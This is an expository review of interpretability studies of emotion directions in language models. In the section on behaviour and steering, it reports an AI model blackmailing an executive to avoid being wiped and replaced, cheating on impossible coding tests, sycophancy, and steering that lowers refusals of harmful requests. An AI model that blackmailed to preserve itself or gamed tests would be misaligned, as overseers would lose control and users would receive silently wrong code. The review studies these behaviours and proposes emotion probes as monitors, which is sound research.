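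Gemma's valence axis was similar to Claude's. It accounted for 26.7% of the variance and correlated with human ratings at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude. With only 45 rated emotions, the 95% interval for Gemma's correlation runs from 0.54 to 0.85, so the difference could easily be sampling variation.

The result for arousal is less certain. Its correlation was 0.67, close to Claude's 0.66, but Hollowell does not count it as replicated. The axis appeared in the expected place only with the full set of 171 emotions and only in the later layers. When Hollowell repeated the analysis on random subsets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43.

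Before its first layer, a transformer looks up a static vector for each token. Hollowell averaged Gemma's static vectors over the same stories and applied the same method. Without any processing by the network, the directions for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means the same direction. The correlation with valence ratings was 0.48, but the correlation with arousal was only 0.18. In Gemma, a good deal of the contrast between pleasant and unpleasant emotions is therefore present in the static vectors, while most of the arousal axis comes from the layers' processing.

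The replication also shows that a model can have emotion directions without any training as an assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues had found signs of this in Claude by measuring the same directions in its base and final versions just before a reply. The two versions' readings correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones. Further training had lowered playful and enthusiastic readings and raised brooding and gloomy ones. This comparison assumes that the directions keep their meaning through that training. Hollowell extracted new directions from a base model, but this supports the assumption only indirectly because the model comes from another company.

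Hollowell then looked at where the Gemma directions respond in 47,274 ordinary documents. The passages with the highest readings were mostly emotional, though an engine patent was among the top passages for both "desperate" and "surprised". For 52.6% of the directions, the token with the highest reading was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". Random directions peaked on such tokens more often, so the emotion directions are somewhat more likely to peak on meaningful words. Still, eight of the ten directions for joyful emotions peaked on the same token, a digit in a placeholder that replaced someone's name. The emotion word appeared in 148 of the top documents, but the peak fell on it only nine times.

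In transcripts like the one from the coding task, where the researchers present readings token by token, a reading that stays high across a passage is therefore better evidence of emotional content there than a spike at one token. Hollowell's figures are for Gemma, and the rate for Claude could differ.

### Local emotions and lasting ones

The emotion readings in Claude change with the text at hand, whereas people usually stay sad for a while after bad news, even if someone tells them a joke. In one transcript, a user asks the assistant to check a contract but forgets to attach it. The "surprised" reading is low on the user's message and jumps when the assistant notices in its reasoning that the file is missing.

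The Anthropic researchers also wrote eight messages that an assistant would answer in a different tone from the user's, such as one from a user who has put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. Readings over the first twenty tokens of the reply correlated at 0.87 with readings at the last token before the reply, but only at 0.59 with readings at the end of the user's message. So by the time the assistant starts to write, the readings have largely shifted from the user's emotion to the tone of the coming reply.

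The researchers built directions from dialogues and found one set for the current speaker's emotion and another, nearly perpendicular set for the other party's. Neither set represents a particular character's emotion throughout the conversation.

The classifier that failed on ordinary documents, which Sofroniew and colleagues call the mixed probe, was an attempt to detect lasting emotions. They trained it on dialogues from five kinds of scenario, each with a preamble describing how a character feels. On held-out dialogues, its accuracy was 71% when the character expressed the emotion naturally, 76% both when the character hid it and when the character was writing a story, 83% when the character was discussing other people, and 39% when the conversation was about a neutral topic.

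The 76% score on hidden emotions is weaker evidence of a private mood in the activations than it looks, because the held-out dialogues were a random tenth of the generated ones. They had the same prompts, author and sort of preamble as the training dialogues, and a probe could score well by picking up traces of any of these. That would explain why it failed on ordinary documents, where its readings were very low and even the top passages had little to do with emotion. Testing on held-out examples of the same kind shows that a probe has not merely memorised its training set, but not that it has learned the intended property.

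The Gemma directions built from stories passed the same two checks when Hollowell applied them. The top passages were generally emotional, and readings on each emotion's own stories exceeded those on natural text by at least one standard deviation, with a median of about two. The mixed probe's failure therefore concerns the stronger claim that Claude's activations hold a character's emotion at every token, whether or not that emotion is relevant. It does not show that emotion directions fail in general.

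*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (Zhang and Zhong, 2025) found that the emotion of a user's message could be decoded from two small language models hundreds of tokens into their replies. The study used about 400,000 short texts in the style of Reddit comments, some real and some written or rewritten by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which also sorted all the texts into six basic emotions and a neutral category. Zhang and Zhong gave test messages to Qwen3-4B and LLaMA 3.2-3B and let each model write up to 512 tokens. A probe then predicted the emotion of the user's message from the activations at one token of the reply, given that token's position.

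The study tested probes at positions up to 400, and accuracy declined over the course of the reply. Anger and fear stayed decodable longest. Accuracy fell quickly for joy, surprise and disgust, although the probes often confused disgust with anger.

The result shows that information about the user's emotion persists, which is weaker than showing that an emotional state persists. The user's message remains in the context, and attention can retrieve it at any token. The reply also contains clues. Zhang and Zhong suggest that anger and fear last because the assistant keeps up a calming or sympathetic tone, whereas it acknowledges joy in a sentence and moves on. If so, someone who read only the reply might also be able to guess how the user felt. Zhang and Zhong do not report how well a classifier does from the reply's text alone, so we can't tell from the curves what the activations add to the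 text.

Their probe also had a hidden layer, and probes of this type did well even on random labels in Hewitt and Liang's experiments. The labels are also noisy. One example under "sadness" tells someone that they are amazing and that "they're all so beautiful!!!!". Both problems make it hard to say exactly what the probe detects, although neither eliminates the persistence.

The probes in the same study used only the last token of the input, whose static vector contains nothing about earlier words. Probes on the static vectors that enter the first layer scored 14%, which is chance for seven categories. A quarter of the way through the network, they scored 64% in Qwen and 74% in LLaMA, and they peaked at 80% and 78% before the last layer. The jump after the first layers mostly shows attention gathering information from earlier tokens into the last one, so it is little evidence against the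 word-vector baseline. Barenholtz and Hollowell found much more in static vectors because they averaged them over a whole text.

### Readings that go with behaviour

Emotion readings are more interesting than a summary of the text if they also predict what a model does. Sofroniew and colleagues first tested this on preferences. They listed 64 activities, from "be trusted with something important to someone" to "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings", and asked the model to choose between the activities in every pair. Each pair appeared in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. From the choices, they computed an Elo score for each activity, the same kind of rating chess players get from their wins and losses. Being trusted scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping with the fraud scored 583.

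In separate prompts, the researchers asked the model how it would feel about each activity and took readings on the words describing the activity. The "blissful" reading correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71 and the "hostile" reading at −0.74. A linear fit to the "blissful" readings therefore accounts for about half the variance in the scores. Both correlations are far stronger than chance would produce with 64 activities, even allowing for their being standout examples from 171 emotions.

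This is still a correlation, because the description of the activity can produce both the reading and the choice. A description of defrauding the elderly contains words associated with hostility, so a high "hostile" reading is expected. Anthropic also trains the model to avoid such tasks, and the model might avoid them without using any emotion direction. The base model gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. Its preferences largely agreed with the final model's, except that the final model consistently ranked misaligned and unsafe activities lower. Training evidently changed how the model ranks harmful tasks, and harmfulness could account for part of the correlation.

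The blackmail test comes closer to the behaviour that worries safety researchers. The assistant reads a company's email and learns that an executive who is about to restrict or replace it is having an affair. The researchers wrote six versions of this prompt and ran each fifty times. They used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final one too often recognised the scenario as a test. The prompts that drew more blackmail had higher "desperate" readings and lower "calm" readings. This held whether the readings were taken on the prompt, at the last token before the reply, or on a fixed opening to the assistant's reasoning.

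All three readings come from text that is the same in all fifty runs of a prompt, so the 300 runs give only six different values of each reading. The readings might help explain why one prompt leads to more blackmail than another, but they cannot explain why the assistant blackmails Kyle in one run and not in another run of the same prompt. Readings on the assistant's own words differ between runs, and they were also higher where there was more blackmail. But those words include the plan to threaten Kyle, so the plan may have raised the readings rather than the reverse.

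The transcript in the paper suggests how a common cause could work. The "desperate" reading rises sharply on an email in which Kyle begs a colleague to keep the affair secret because exposure would destroy his marriage. Kyle is the desperate person at that point, and the assistant can infer from his panic that a threat would probably succeed. A version of the prompt with a more frightened Kyle could therefore raise the reading and make blackmail more likely, even if the model never used the "desperate" direction to decide what to do.

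Sofroniew and colleagues suggest running emotion probes as live monitors, so that a strong "desperate" or "angry" reading triggers extra scrutiny of the output. When the text includes other people's emails, such a monitor would have to distinguish the sender's panic from anything to do with the assistant. They say only that the correlation suggests the emotion representations "may be involved in the behavior". They then changed the "desperate" and "calm" activations directly, and the rate of blackmail changed as well.

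## Adding an emotion direction during inference

Sofroniew and colleagues made this change by steering during inference, the running of a model whose training is complete. At each chosen layer and token, the residual stream vector *h* becomes

*h* + *a* · *n* · *v*,

where *v* is the emotion direction scaled to length 1, *n* is the average length of the residual stream vectors at that layer over a large dataset, and *a* is the strength. A strength of 0.05 adds a vector one twentieth as long as a typical activation, and a negative strength subtracts one. The rest of the network then processes the altered vector as usual.

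Because *v* has length 1, the operation raises the projection onto *v* by exactly *a* × *n* and doesn't change the component perpendicular to *v*. If *h* has the typical length and starts out perpendicular to *v*, its cosine similarity with *v* rises from 0 to *a*/√(1 + *a*²). The new similarity is about 0.05 at a strength of 0.05 and about 0.45 at a strength of 0.5.

If a model behaves differently when researchers add an emotion direction to its activations, they know that the addition can change its behaviour in that setting. The prompt is the same with and without the added direction, so its wording can't explain the difference.

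The simplest check is whether steering changes emotional language. Sofroniew and colleagues asked "How does he feel?", started the assistant's answer with "He feels", and steered on those opening tokens at a strength of 0.5. Each direction made its own emotion word more likely and the others less likely. When the question was "How do you feel?", the "desperate" direction also made related words such as "angry", "guilty" and "afraid" more likely. The model's full answers about itself were less emotional than those about "him", and more often expressed doubt about whether it felt anything. When asked "What just happened?", the steered model still replied that the conversation had only begun, and it mentioned no events from the stories used to derive the directions. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) likewise reports that steering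 with directions taken from probes shifts how positive or negative generated text is.

These results concern emotion as a subject or a tone. We would expect a direction built from sad stories to make a model write about sadness. The experiments on choices, blackmail and code test whether the directions also affect tasks that aren't about emotion.

### Choices between activities

In the preference test, the model chose between pairs of activities by answering A or B. To test for a causal effect, Sofroniew and colleagues split the 64 activities into two equal groups. They steered on the words describing the activities in one group, left the other group's words unchanged, and repeated all the comparisons. They did this with 35 emotion directions, at a strength of 0.5 in the middle layers.

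Steering with "blissful" raised the steered activities' Elo scores by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. If the scores follow the chess scale, the model would go from choosing an activity half the time to choosing it about 77% of the time with "blissful" and about 15% of the time with "hostile". These effects are large, but they would not reverse the model's strongest preferences. Being trusted with something important scored 1,882 points more than helping to defraud elderly people, about nine times the effect of "blissful".

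Across the 35 directions, the more strongly a direction's readings correlated with the Elo scores in unsteered runs, the further steering with it tended to move those scores (correlation 0.85). This is the study's best evidence linking steering to the model's ordinary readings, because steering that merely garbled the descriptions would not be expected to produce this pattern. The correlation was similar in the base model (0.87), so the effect doesn't depend on training the model as an assistant.

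However, a single axis from unpleasant to pleasant could produce most of this pattern. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude rate how pleasant each emotion is. The more pleasant the emotion, the more its readings tended to go with liked activities, with a correlation of 0.76. The 35 directions therefore provide far fewer than 35 independent tests. The results are better evidence for a causal role for pleasantness than for separate roles for bliss, pride or hostility.

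The appendix reports that the "blissful" and "hostile" readings correlated with preferences about equally well at every layer, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. A probe can therefore predict the model's choices from a late layer even though changing the activations there does little. The researchers suggest that attention heads in the middle layers may select the preferred option by the valence of the words describing it. If so, steering at later layers comes too late to affect the choice, much as patching an object's token did in the last layers of Huang and Chang's image model.

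The main experiment used a steering strength at which the model may no longer have interpreted the activities correctly. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to describe defrauding elderly people while steering with "blissful". At a strength of 0.1, it still refused. At 0.3, it called the fraud "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, it left out the fraud and wrote about brightening someone's day. Some of the 212 points may therefore come from the model misinterpreting activities as vaguely delightful and choosing them for that reason.

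### Blackmail and impossible tests

To test the behaviours that worry safety researchers, Sofroniew and colleagues used much smaller strengths, between −0.1 and +0.1, and steered throughout the task. The table gives results for the list-summing task and for one version of the blackmail scenario, in which the assistant learns that Kyle, the executive having the affair, is due to wipe and replace it in seven minutes.

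| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the list-summing task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" (+0.05) | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" (−0.05) | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" (−0.05) | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" (+0.05) | 0% | 0% |

The blackmail figures come from the early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they can't be used to estimate how often the released model would blackmail someone.

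The list-summing task was one of seven coding tasks in which the model could pass the tests only by cheating. Across all seven, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% when the researchers steered away from "desperate" at −0.1 to about 70% when they steered towards it at +0.1. With "calm", the rate fell from about 65% to about 10% over the same range. How often the model cheated without steering varied by task, but most tasks showed the same trend.

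Steering towards "desperate" at +0.05 produced the run that cheated without visible emotion. The assistant first tried the built-in sum function, then took the same shortcut as in the unsteered transcript. Its code checks at most ten elements of a list, which can have as many as 100,000, before applying the formula to the whole list. A list that broke the pattern at the eleventh element would get a wrong sum with no warning. Someone reading the transcript could have seen the shortcut, but nothing in the tone would have alerted them to it. Steering away from "calm" left visible traces of emotion that grew with the steering strength.

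Other emotions had less simple effects. Steering towards "angry" increased blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025 and reduced it after that. At +0.1, the assistant still did harm by emailing the whole company about Kyle's affair, which destroyed the leverage it would have needed for blackmail. Steering strongly away from "calm" often had the same result. The blackmail rate alone would therefore misrepresent the effect of strong steering, and Sofroniew and colleagues discovered this only by reading the transcripts.

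Steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so pleasantness cannot explain the effect here, although it largely seemed to explain the effect on preferences. Steering away from "nervous" increased blackmail. In those runs, the assistant sounded confident and expressed few moral reservations, whereas in unsteered runs it usually expressed some ethical concern even when it resorted to blackmail. These results would be hard to predict from a simple rule that negative emotions make a model misbehave.

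Steering towards "calm" prevented cheating on the coding task, but Sofroniew and colleagues found that it also increased sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when the assistant should correct them. Steering towards "happy" or "loving" did the same, and steering away from any of the three made the assistant harsher. One user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. The unsteered assistant politely suggested coincidence and proposed a test. With "loving" at +0.1, it told the user that the art "connects past, present and future". With "calm" at −0.1, it swore at the user and demanded that they see a psychiatrist immediately.

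### A coordinate that ordinary runs leave silent

Adding "desperate" can make the model cheat even if the "desperate" state doesn't contribute to cheating when nobody adds it. An extension of the toy model shows why. As before, let *e* be +1 for a calm prompt and −1 for a desperate one. In a coding session, the activation is *h* = (*e*, *e*, 0), and the output is *y* = 2*h*₂ + 5*h*₃. The third coordinate has the largest weight, but it is always zero in these sessions, so the output is 2*e*.

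Suppose the third coordinate does carry emotion when the model reads stories, so that *h* = (*e*, *e*, *e*). Researchers who build a direction from stories subtract the average desperate activation from the average calm one and get (2, 2, 2), which points along (1, 1, 1). If they then add (1, 1, 1) during a coding session with a desperate prompt, they get the following.

| Coding session with a desperate prompt | Activation *h* | Output *y* |
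|---|---|---|
| No steering | (−1, −1, 0) | −2 |
| Steering by (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 5 |

The output rises by 7. Of this, 2 comes from the second coordinate, which affects the output in ordinary sessions, and 5 comes from the third, which does not. An ordinary change in *e* of the same size would raise the output by only 2, so steering exaggerates the emotion's effect by a factor of 3.5. If the weight on the second coordinate were 0 instead of 2, the emotion would have no effect on ordinary coding sessions, but steering would raise the output by 5.

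Watching the probe doesn't reveal the problem, because in ordinary sessions the projection onto (1, 1, 1) is *e* + *e* + 0 = 2*e*, which rises and falls with the emotion even though the most influential coordinate stays at zero. So when the "desperate" reading rises in real coding sessions as tests fail, that doesn't show that the part of the direction that drives cheating is active. Steering in the opposite direction doesn't reveal the problem either, because subtracting (1, 1, 1) pushes the third coordinate from zero to −1 and lowers the output by 7.

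Claude's emotion directions came from fiction, as in the example. A language model learns from its training text how desperate characters act, and it may have pathways that use this knowledge when it writes about them. Adding a direction extracted from stories to a coding session could activate a pathway that is normally inactive there. Nobody has shown that this happened in the coding experiment, but the change in cheating would look the same either way.

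How much the possibility matters depends on how the result will be used. *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, Luo Lab's summary of the research, concludes that "a kind of psychiatric monitoring and intervention" could be useful for language models. Luo Lab is a neuroscience laboratory at Stanford. The steering results directly support intervention, because adding "calm" reduced cheating whatever route the effect took. Monitoring relies on readings from unsteered runs, which steering does not directly test.

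### Activations outside the normal range

Steering can also activate a pathway that is normally inactive, by pushing the reading along an emotion direction beyond its usual range. Suppose that this reading, *r*, usually stays at or below 0.1, and that a unit in a later layer outputs max(0, *r* − 0.1). The unit then outputs 0 at all usual readings, so ordinary changes in the emotion have no effect through it. If steering raises the reading to 0.45, the unit outputs 0.35, and the experiment would show an effect that the emotion never has at its usual levels.

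Sofroniew and colleagues' own measurements give a rough idea of how strong their steering was. They measured the cosine similarity between each emotion direction and the activations at the last token before the assistant's reply, averaged over a mixture of neutral and challenging prompts. In the final model, these averages ranged from −0.044 for "impatient" to 0.050 for "empathetic", with "desperate" at −0.013. Steering at +0.05 would raise "desperate" to about 0.037, near the top of that range. Individual prompts can give more extreme values, so the strength used in the blackmail and cheating experiments may well be within the range the model encounters. The preference experiment used a strength of 0.5, which is ten times as large.

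Steering can produce a reading that is within the normal range but unusual for its context. The "desperate" reading normally changes from phrase to phrase, but steering throughout a task adds the same amount whether the assistant is reading the instructions, importing a library or celebrating a success. This can create a sustained state that Sofroniew and colleagues did not find in unsteered runs. When researchers steer at several layers in succession, the additions also accumulate, because each layer passes on the vector it receives along with its own update.

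Testing many small strengths would help identify which pathway is responsible for a change in behaviour. If it were the unit with a threshold, behaviour would stay the same until the reading reached 0.1 and then start to change. An effect that begins at very small strengths and grows steadily is easier to attribute to a pathway that was already operating, though the silent coordinate in the toy model would also respond in proportion. The anger result shows that testing a single strength can be misleading. An experiment at +0.025 alone would have suggested that anger promotes blackmail, while one at a high strength might have suggested the opposite.

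### Random directions and other comparisons

Adding a large enough vector in any direction will damage a network's output, so researchers often repeat a steering experiment with random directions. Sofroniew and colleagues describe no such control for their steering experiments in the main text or the appendix. Some of their other results partly make up for this. Steering with "desperate" raised cheating and steering with "calm" lowered it, and each effect reversed when the sign changed. Damage alone would probably not produce this pattern. Damage also seems unlikely to explain the rise in blackmail from 22% to 72%, because the assistant has to notice the affair, connect it to the person who controls the shutdown, and write a threat in time.

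For the same reason, the reductions in blackmail are less informative than the increases. Anything that disrupts the assistant's planning could stop it from reaching the threat, which might be why "happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail. Steering towards "calm" probably did more than disrupt planning, since steering away from it increased blackmail. But only a control that steers in a meaningless direction could show how much of the fall from 22% to 0% came from disruption.

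Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, did include random directions. They tested three smaller open models, Meta's Llama 3.1-8B and two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They computed directions for 27 emotions from labelled Reddit comments, then derived a valence axis and an arousal axis from those directions. They steered the models along each axis at every layer and token and counted how often the models refused requests.

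Lower arousal made Llama refuse more, and higher arousal made it refuse less. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, Llama refused 87% of the time without steering and 5% at the strongest positive setting, 0.45. On XSTest, which checks for needless refusals of harmless requests, refusals rose from 8% to 86% at −0.45. Nine random directions left the refusal rate within 2 or 3 percentage points of the baseline at every strength. (These strengths are not comparable with Anthropic's. The Qwen models needed values about seven times as large as Llama's for a similar effect.)

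The random controls show that not just any vector of this length would have the same effect, but they are a weak test of whether the effect has to do with emotion. For small strengths, the change in an output is roughly *an*(*v* · *g*), where *g* is the gradient, the direction in which the output is most sensitive. In a space of *d* dimensions, a random unit vector typically overlaps with *g* by only about 1/√*d* of its length. Llama 3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so the overlap is about 1/64. Almost any direction that the later layers use will therefore change the output more than a random one, even if it is unrelated to emotion.

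A random vector of the same length as the emotion direction may also disrupt the model's replies much less. At strengths up to 0.20, fewer than 2% of Llama's replies in the refusal tests were what Sun and colleagues call out-of-distribution, meaning that the text had broken down in some way. At 0.45, 29% to 71% of replies were out-of-distribution for arousal and 84% to 94% for negative valence. The random vectors left the refusal rate unchanged, which would be unlikely if they had broken down most replies, so they evidently matched the emotion directions in length but not in disruption. To match disruption, a researcher could lengthen the random vector until it spoiled as many replies as the emotion direction did, and then compare refusal rates.

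Damaged output might explain part of the largest changes in refusal rate. Incoherent replies don't count as refusals, so when the refusal rate on HarmBench fell to 5%, many of the replies that weren't refusals may still have been useless. The effects at lower strengths are smaller but easier to interpret. On HarmBench, the refusal rate went from 86.5% to 82.5% at +0.10 and to 90.0% at −0.10, while accuracy on a set of math problems stayed within 1% of its baseline. In the larger Qwen model, the refusal rate ranged from 67.0% to 95.5%, around a baseline of 89.5%, and under 1% of replies were incoherent at any strength. Arousal steering can therefore change the refusal rate without making the output incoherent.

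Sun and colleagues report that all nine random control directions had similarly flat effects on refusals. This is puzzling because some of them lay within the plane formed by the valence and arousal axes, so each of those was a mixture of the two. Since steering along either axis changed refusals, one would expect most mixtures to change them as well. The effects of the two axes could cancel in a few mixtures, but it would be a coincidence for the random draws to land on those.

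A stricter test of whether the emotion matters would compare the effects of steering with other meaningful directions. The words that the "desperate" direction promotes most include "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt", and both the blackmail scenario and the coding task involve time limits. A direction for urgency or for determination to finish, built from stories in which nobody despairs, might raise cheating just as much. If it did, the steering result would still be valid, but "desperation" would be too specific a name for its cause. Sofroniew and colleagues say that their method could extract many concepts besides emotions and that they don't claim emotions have a special status.

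The researchers ran one comparison of this kind, using what they call deflection directions. They built these from dialogues in which a character conceals an emotion, and the directions respond to text such as someone insisting "I am not angry" when they have reason to be. The "anger deflection" reading rose more than the ordinary "angry" reading while the assistant wrote its polite blackmail email, but steering with deflection directions had modest or insignificant effects on the rate of blackmail. These directions are a closer comparison than random vectors because they came from the same model and had an interpretable meaning, and one of them was active during the behaviour. They also show that a reading can rise during blackmail even when steering with its direction has little effect on the blackmail rate.

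### Whether steering works by changing particular words

Sun and colleagues propose an explanation for their results that needs no emotional state. At the end of a transformer, each possible token *t* has a vector *u*ₜ, and its score is approximately the product *h* · *u*ₜ. The difference between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio between the tokens' probabilities. Adding *anv* to the final activation therefore changes the log ratio for the words "I" and "Here" by

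*an*(*v* · *u*("I") − *v* · *u*("Here")).

Adding an emotion direction could change whether a model refuses just by changing which word it is likely to write first. Of Llama's refusals, 83.4% began with "I", usually followed by "can't", compared with 4.6% of its compliant replies, which typically began with words such as "Here" and "Yes". Once a model has written "I can't", a refusal is the natural way to continue. If an emotion direction happens to make "I" less likely and "Here" more likely, it will reduce refusals without changing how the model assesses the request. Sun and colleagues call this lexical mediation.

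They found that the first word shifted as the account predicts. On HarmBench without steering, the average probability that a reply began with a refusal word was 89.6%, and the refusal rate was 86.5%. At an arousal strength of +0.30, these fell to 65.4% and 59.5%. At −0.30, they rose to 96.8% and 93.5%.

To test whether the words matter causally, they picked 21 tokens that distinguish refusals from compliant replies, recorded each token's score at the first position of a reply, and froze it at that value for the rest of the reply. This cut refusals from 86.5% to 26.0% without steering, and from 90.0% to 44.0% with arousal steering at −0.10. Freezing the scores of 21 random tokens had no effect in either case.

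Sun and colleagues conclude that steering operates through these words, since both the ordinary refusals and the steering effect collapse when the scores are frozen. Their numbers support the claim about ordinary refusals much better than the one about steering. With the tokens frozen, steering still raised refusals by 18 points, from 26.0% to 44.0%, so its effect did not collapse. Without freezing, the difference was only 3.5 points, but the two aren't directly comparable, because a rate of 86.5% leaves little room to rise, and steering at the first position had presumably already changed the frozen scores in the steered runs. A better test would freeze the tokens in steered runs at their scores from unsteered runs. It would also help to freeze equally common words as a control, since a reply depends on "I" far more than on most of the vocabulary.

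The geometry only loosely fits the idea that steering works mainly by promoting refusal or compliance words directly. Averaged over the tokens, these two groups of words differed by 0.023 along the valence axis and by about 0.007 along the arousal axis. Valence should therefore have been the more effective axis, but arousal controlled refusals more consistently. Removing the 500 neurons most aligned with refusal words also lowered refusals by only about 5%. Sun and colleagues do not claim that lexical mediation is the only mechanism, and they say steering may also affect planning and attention.

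Every behaviour of a language model appears as a change in word probabilities, so the lexical account is informative only if it means that the direction promotes certain words directly and the behaviour follows from them. One could test this by removing from *v* its components along the vectors of the 21 tokens, so that it no longer directly changes those tokens' scores at the last step. If steering with the adjusted direction still changed refusals as much, the effect would have to come from the processing between adding the direction and the last step.

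Anthropic's preference experiment is evidence against emotional word associations as a general explanation for steering effects. Sofroniew and colleagues steered on the words describing an activity, but the model answered with a letter at a later position, so the steering could affect the answer only through attention. Promoting the letter A would not favour the steered activities, because each pair appeared in both orders. The sycophancy results of Sun and colleagues are also hard to explain by word associations. On one set of multiple-choice political questions, the model agreed with the user 78% of the time without steering, 61% at an arousal strength of −0.30 and 84% at +0.30. Word associations would not explain these changes unless the answer that matched the user's view tended to have the same label.

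Cheating on the coding tasks lies somewhere between these cases. No single opening word commits the assistant to a shortcut, and the run steered towards "desperate" began with the honest solution and contained no obviously emotional language. But steering could still have affected the outcome through the words the assistant wrote. After the failed test, it wrote "maybe I can cache results or use a formula", which led to the shortcut. Steering may have only made this sentence more likely, in which case an unsteered model given the same sentence would probably have cheated too. To find out, researchers need to keep the words the same while varying the activations.

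## Removing or swapping the state

Steering shows that adding more of the "desperate" direction can increase cheating, but not whether the amount already present in the original coding session affected the model's behaviour. To test that, researchers have to remove the state, or replace it with the state from another run, and see whether the behaviour changes.

### Ablation and negative steering

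To ablate a direction *v* of length 1, researchers replace each activation vector *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*.

The reading is *h* · *v*, so this subtracts the whole component of *h* along *v*. The new reading is *h*′ · *v* = *h* · *v* − *h* · *v* = 0, and the part of *h* perpendicular to *v* stays the same.

Steering by a negative amount subtracts the same vector whatever the reading is. If the readings at three tokens are 0.3, 0 and −0.1, steering by −0.2 changes them to 0.1, −0.2 and −0.3, while ablation changes them all to 0. Steering keeps the differences between the readings, so a later layer could still respond to them, but ablation removes them.

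Sofroniew and colleagues stopped Claude cheating on the list-summing task by steering away from "desperate" at a strength of −0.05. This would lower the average cosine similarity with the "desperate" direction from −0.013 to about −0.063, which is below the average for any of the 171 emotions. The result shows what happens when the model is unusually undesperate, but ordinary variation in the similarity might still have no effect on cheating.

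Ablation would move an average of −0.013 to 0, which is a slight increase. A reading of 0 therefore doesn't mean that the emotion is absent. Researchers can avoid this problem by setting the reading to its average on neutral text, *m*, instead of to zero:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v* − *m*)*v*.

Ablation can also fail in practice. *Centered Ablation* (2026) argues that ablating a direction at the last layer can have too little effect or make the output collapse. Its emotion experiment, which covers four emotions and eight models, has a useful design. Each model writes stories about a character who feels the target emotion while the researchers ablate that emotion's direction. It also writes stories about the other emotions, which should survive the ablation, and answers ordinary requests, which should show any general damage. Without ablation, a judge recognised the intended emotion in only 57%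 to 93% of stories, so if a story written under ablation has no recognisable sadness, the ablation may not be the cause.

### Mediated effects

Patching replaces a state instead of deleting it. Researchers run the model on an emotional prompt and record its activations at a chosen layer and token. They then run it on a neutral prompt, insert the recorded activations at the corresponding place, and compare the result with a run on the same neutral prompt without the insertion. Any difference between these two runs comes from the inserted activations.

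Suppose a model cuts corners on a coding task at the following rates. The numbers are invented.

| Prompt | State at the chosen layer and token | Corner-cutting |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | From the neutral run | 10% |
| Emotional | From the emotional run | 40% |
| Neutral | From the emotional run | 25% |

The emotional prompt raises corner-cutting by 40 − 10 = 30 points in total. Inserting the emotional state into the neutral run raises it by 25 − 10 = 15 points. This is the mediated effect, the part of the prompt's influence that passes through the state. On this measure, the other 15 points come from the prompt's influence through other routes. For example, later layers might use attention to retrieve the emotional words directly from the prompt.

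Researchers can also do the opposite swap, inserting the neutral state into the emotional run. If corner-cutting fell from 40% to 20%, the state would account for 20 points by this measure. The two measures agree when the state and the rest of the prompt have separate effects that add up. They can differ if the state matters more when the prompt also gives a reason to hurry, or if another part of the network compensates when the emotional state is missing.

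Estimating rates like these precisely also takes many runs. With 100 runs in each condition, the 95% interval for the mediated effect of 15 points would extend from about 5 to 25 points. The researchers could then say that some of the effect passes through the state, but not whether that share is a sixth or most of it.

Patching has an advantage over steering, which is that the inserted state arose by itself in a real run, so researchers don't have to guess a realistic strength. However, a whole activation vector carries much more than emotion. If the emotional prompt mentions a deadline and the neutral one doesn't, the patch may carry the deadline too. Researchers can instead move only the component along an emotion direction. If *h*ₙ comes from the neutral run and *h*ₑ from the emotional one, the patched vector is

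*h*ₙ + ((*h*ₑ − *h*ₙ) · *v*)*v*.

This is a more specific test of the emotion direction, but it can produce combinations of activations that never occur in ordinary runs.

### Naming an emotion

Most studies that remove or replace emotional states test whether a model can recognise and name the emotion in a text or picture. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) used short accounts of real events whose writers had reported which of 13 emotions they felt. One of the texts labelled "pride" is about baking a strawberry cobbler. Ten open models had to give the emotion as their next word. They matched the writer's label at least about 40% of the time, compared with about 50% for human readers and 7% for guessing. The researchers analysed only the texts that a model had labelled correctly.

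They took the activations at the last token of one text and patched them into a run on a text with a different emotion, five neighbouring layers at a time. A patch succeeded if the model's answer changed to the emotion of the first text. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, patching the residual stream did nothing in the early layers and usually succeeded from about layer 10 onward.

It is unsurprising that patching works in the last layers, because the model is about to turn the residual stream at that token into its answer. The patch could be carrying the upcoming word "pride" rather than an emotional state. Patching only what attention adds to the stream is more informative, and it worked only in a few middle layers, around 9 to 11 in this model. Tak and colleagues suggest that attention in these layers gathers emotional information from earlier tokens into the last one.

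They also knocked out parts of the network by setting their output to zero or replacing it with a random vector of the same length. Knocking out attention in the same middle layers damaged the answers most, while knocking it out in later layers had little effect. A grammatical task with a similar format depended mainly on the final layers, which makes it less likely that the middle layers are just needed to answer questions in general.

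Tak and colleagues connected these results to appraisal theory, which holds that emotions arise from a person's appraisals of a situation, such as how pleasant it is and who is responsible. For example, blaming someone else is associated with anger, and blaming oneself with guilt. They fitted a direction for each appraisal, removed the part that the other appraisals' directions could reproduce, and added the remainder to Llama's activations at layer 9. Increasing "other-agency", the sense that someone else was responsible, produced more answers of "anger", and decreasing it produced more answers of "guilt". Increasing pleasantness produced more answers of "joy" and "pride".

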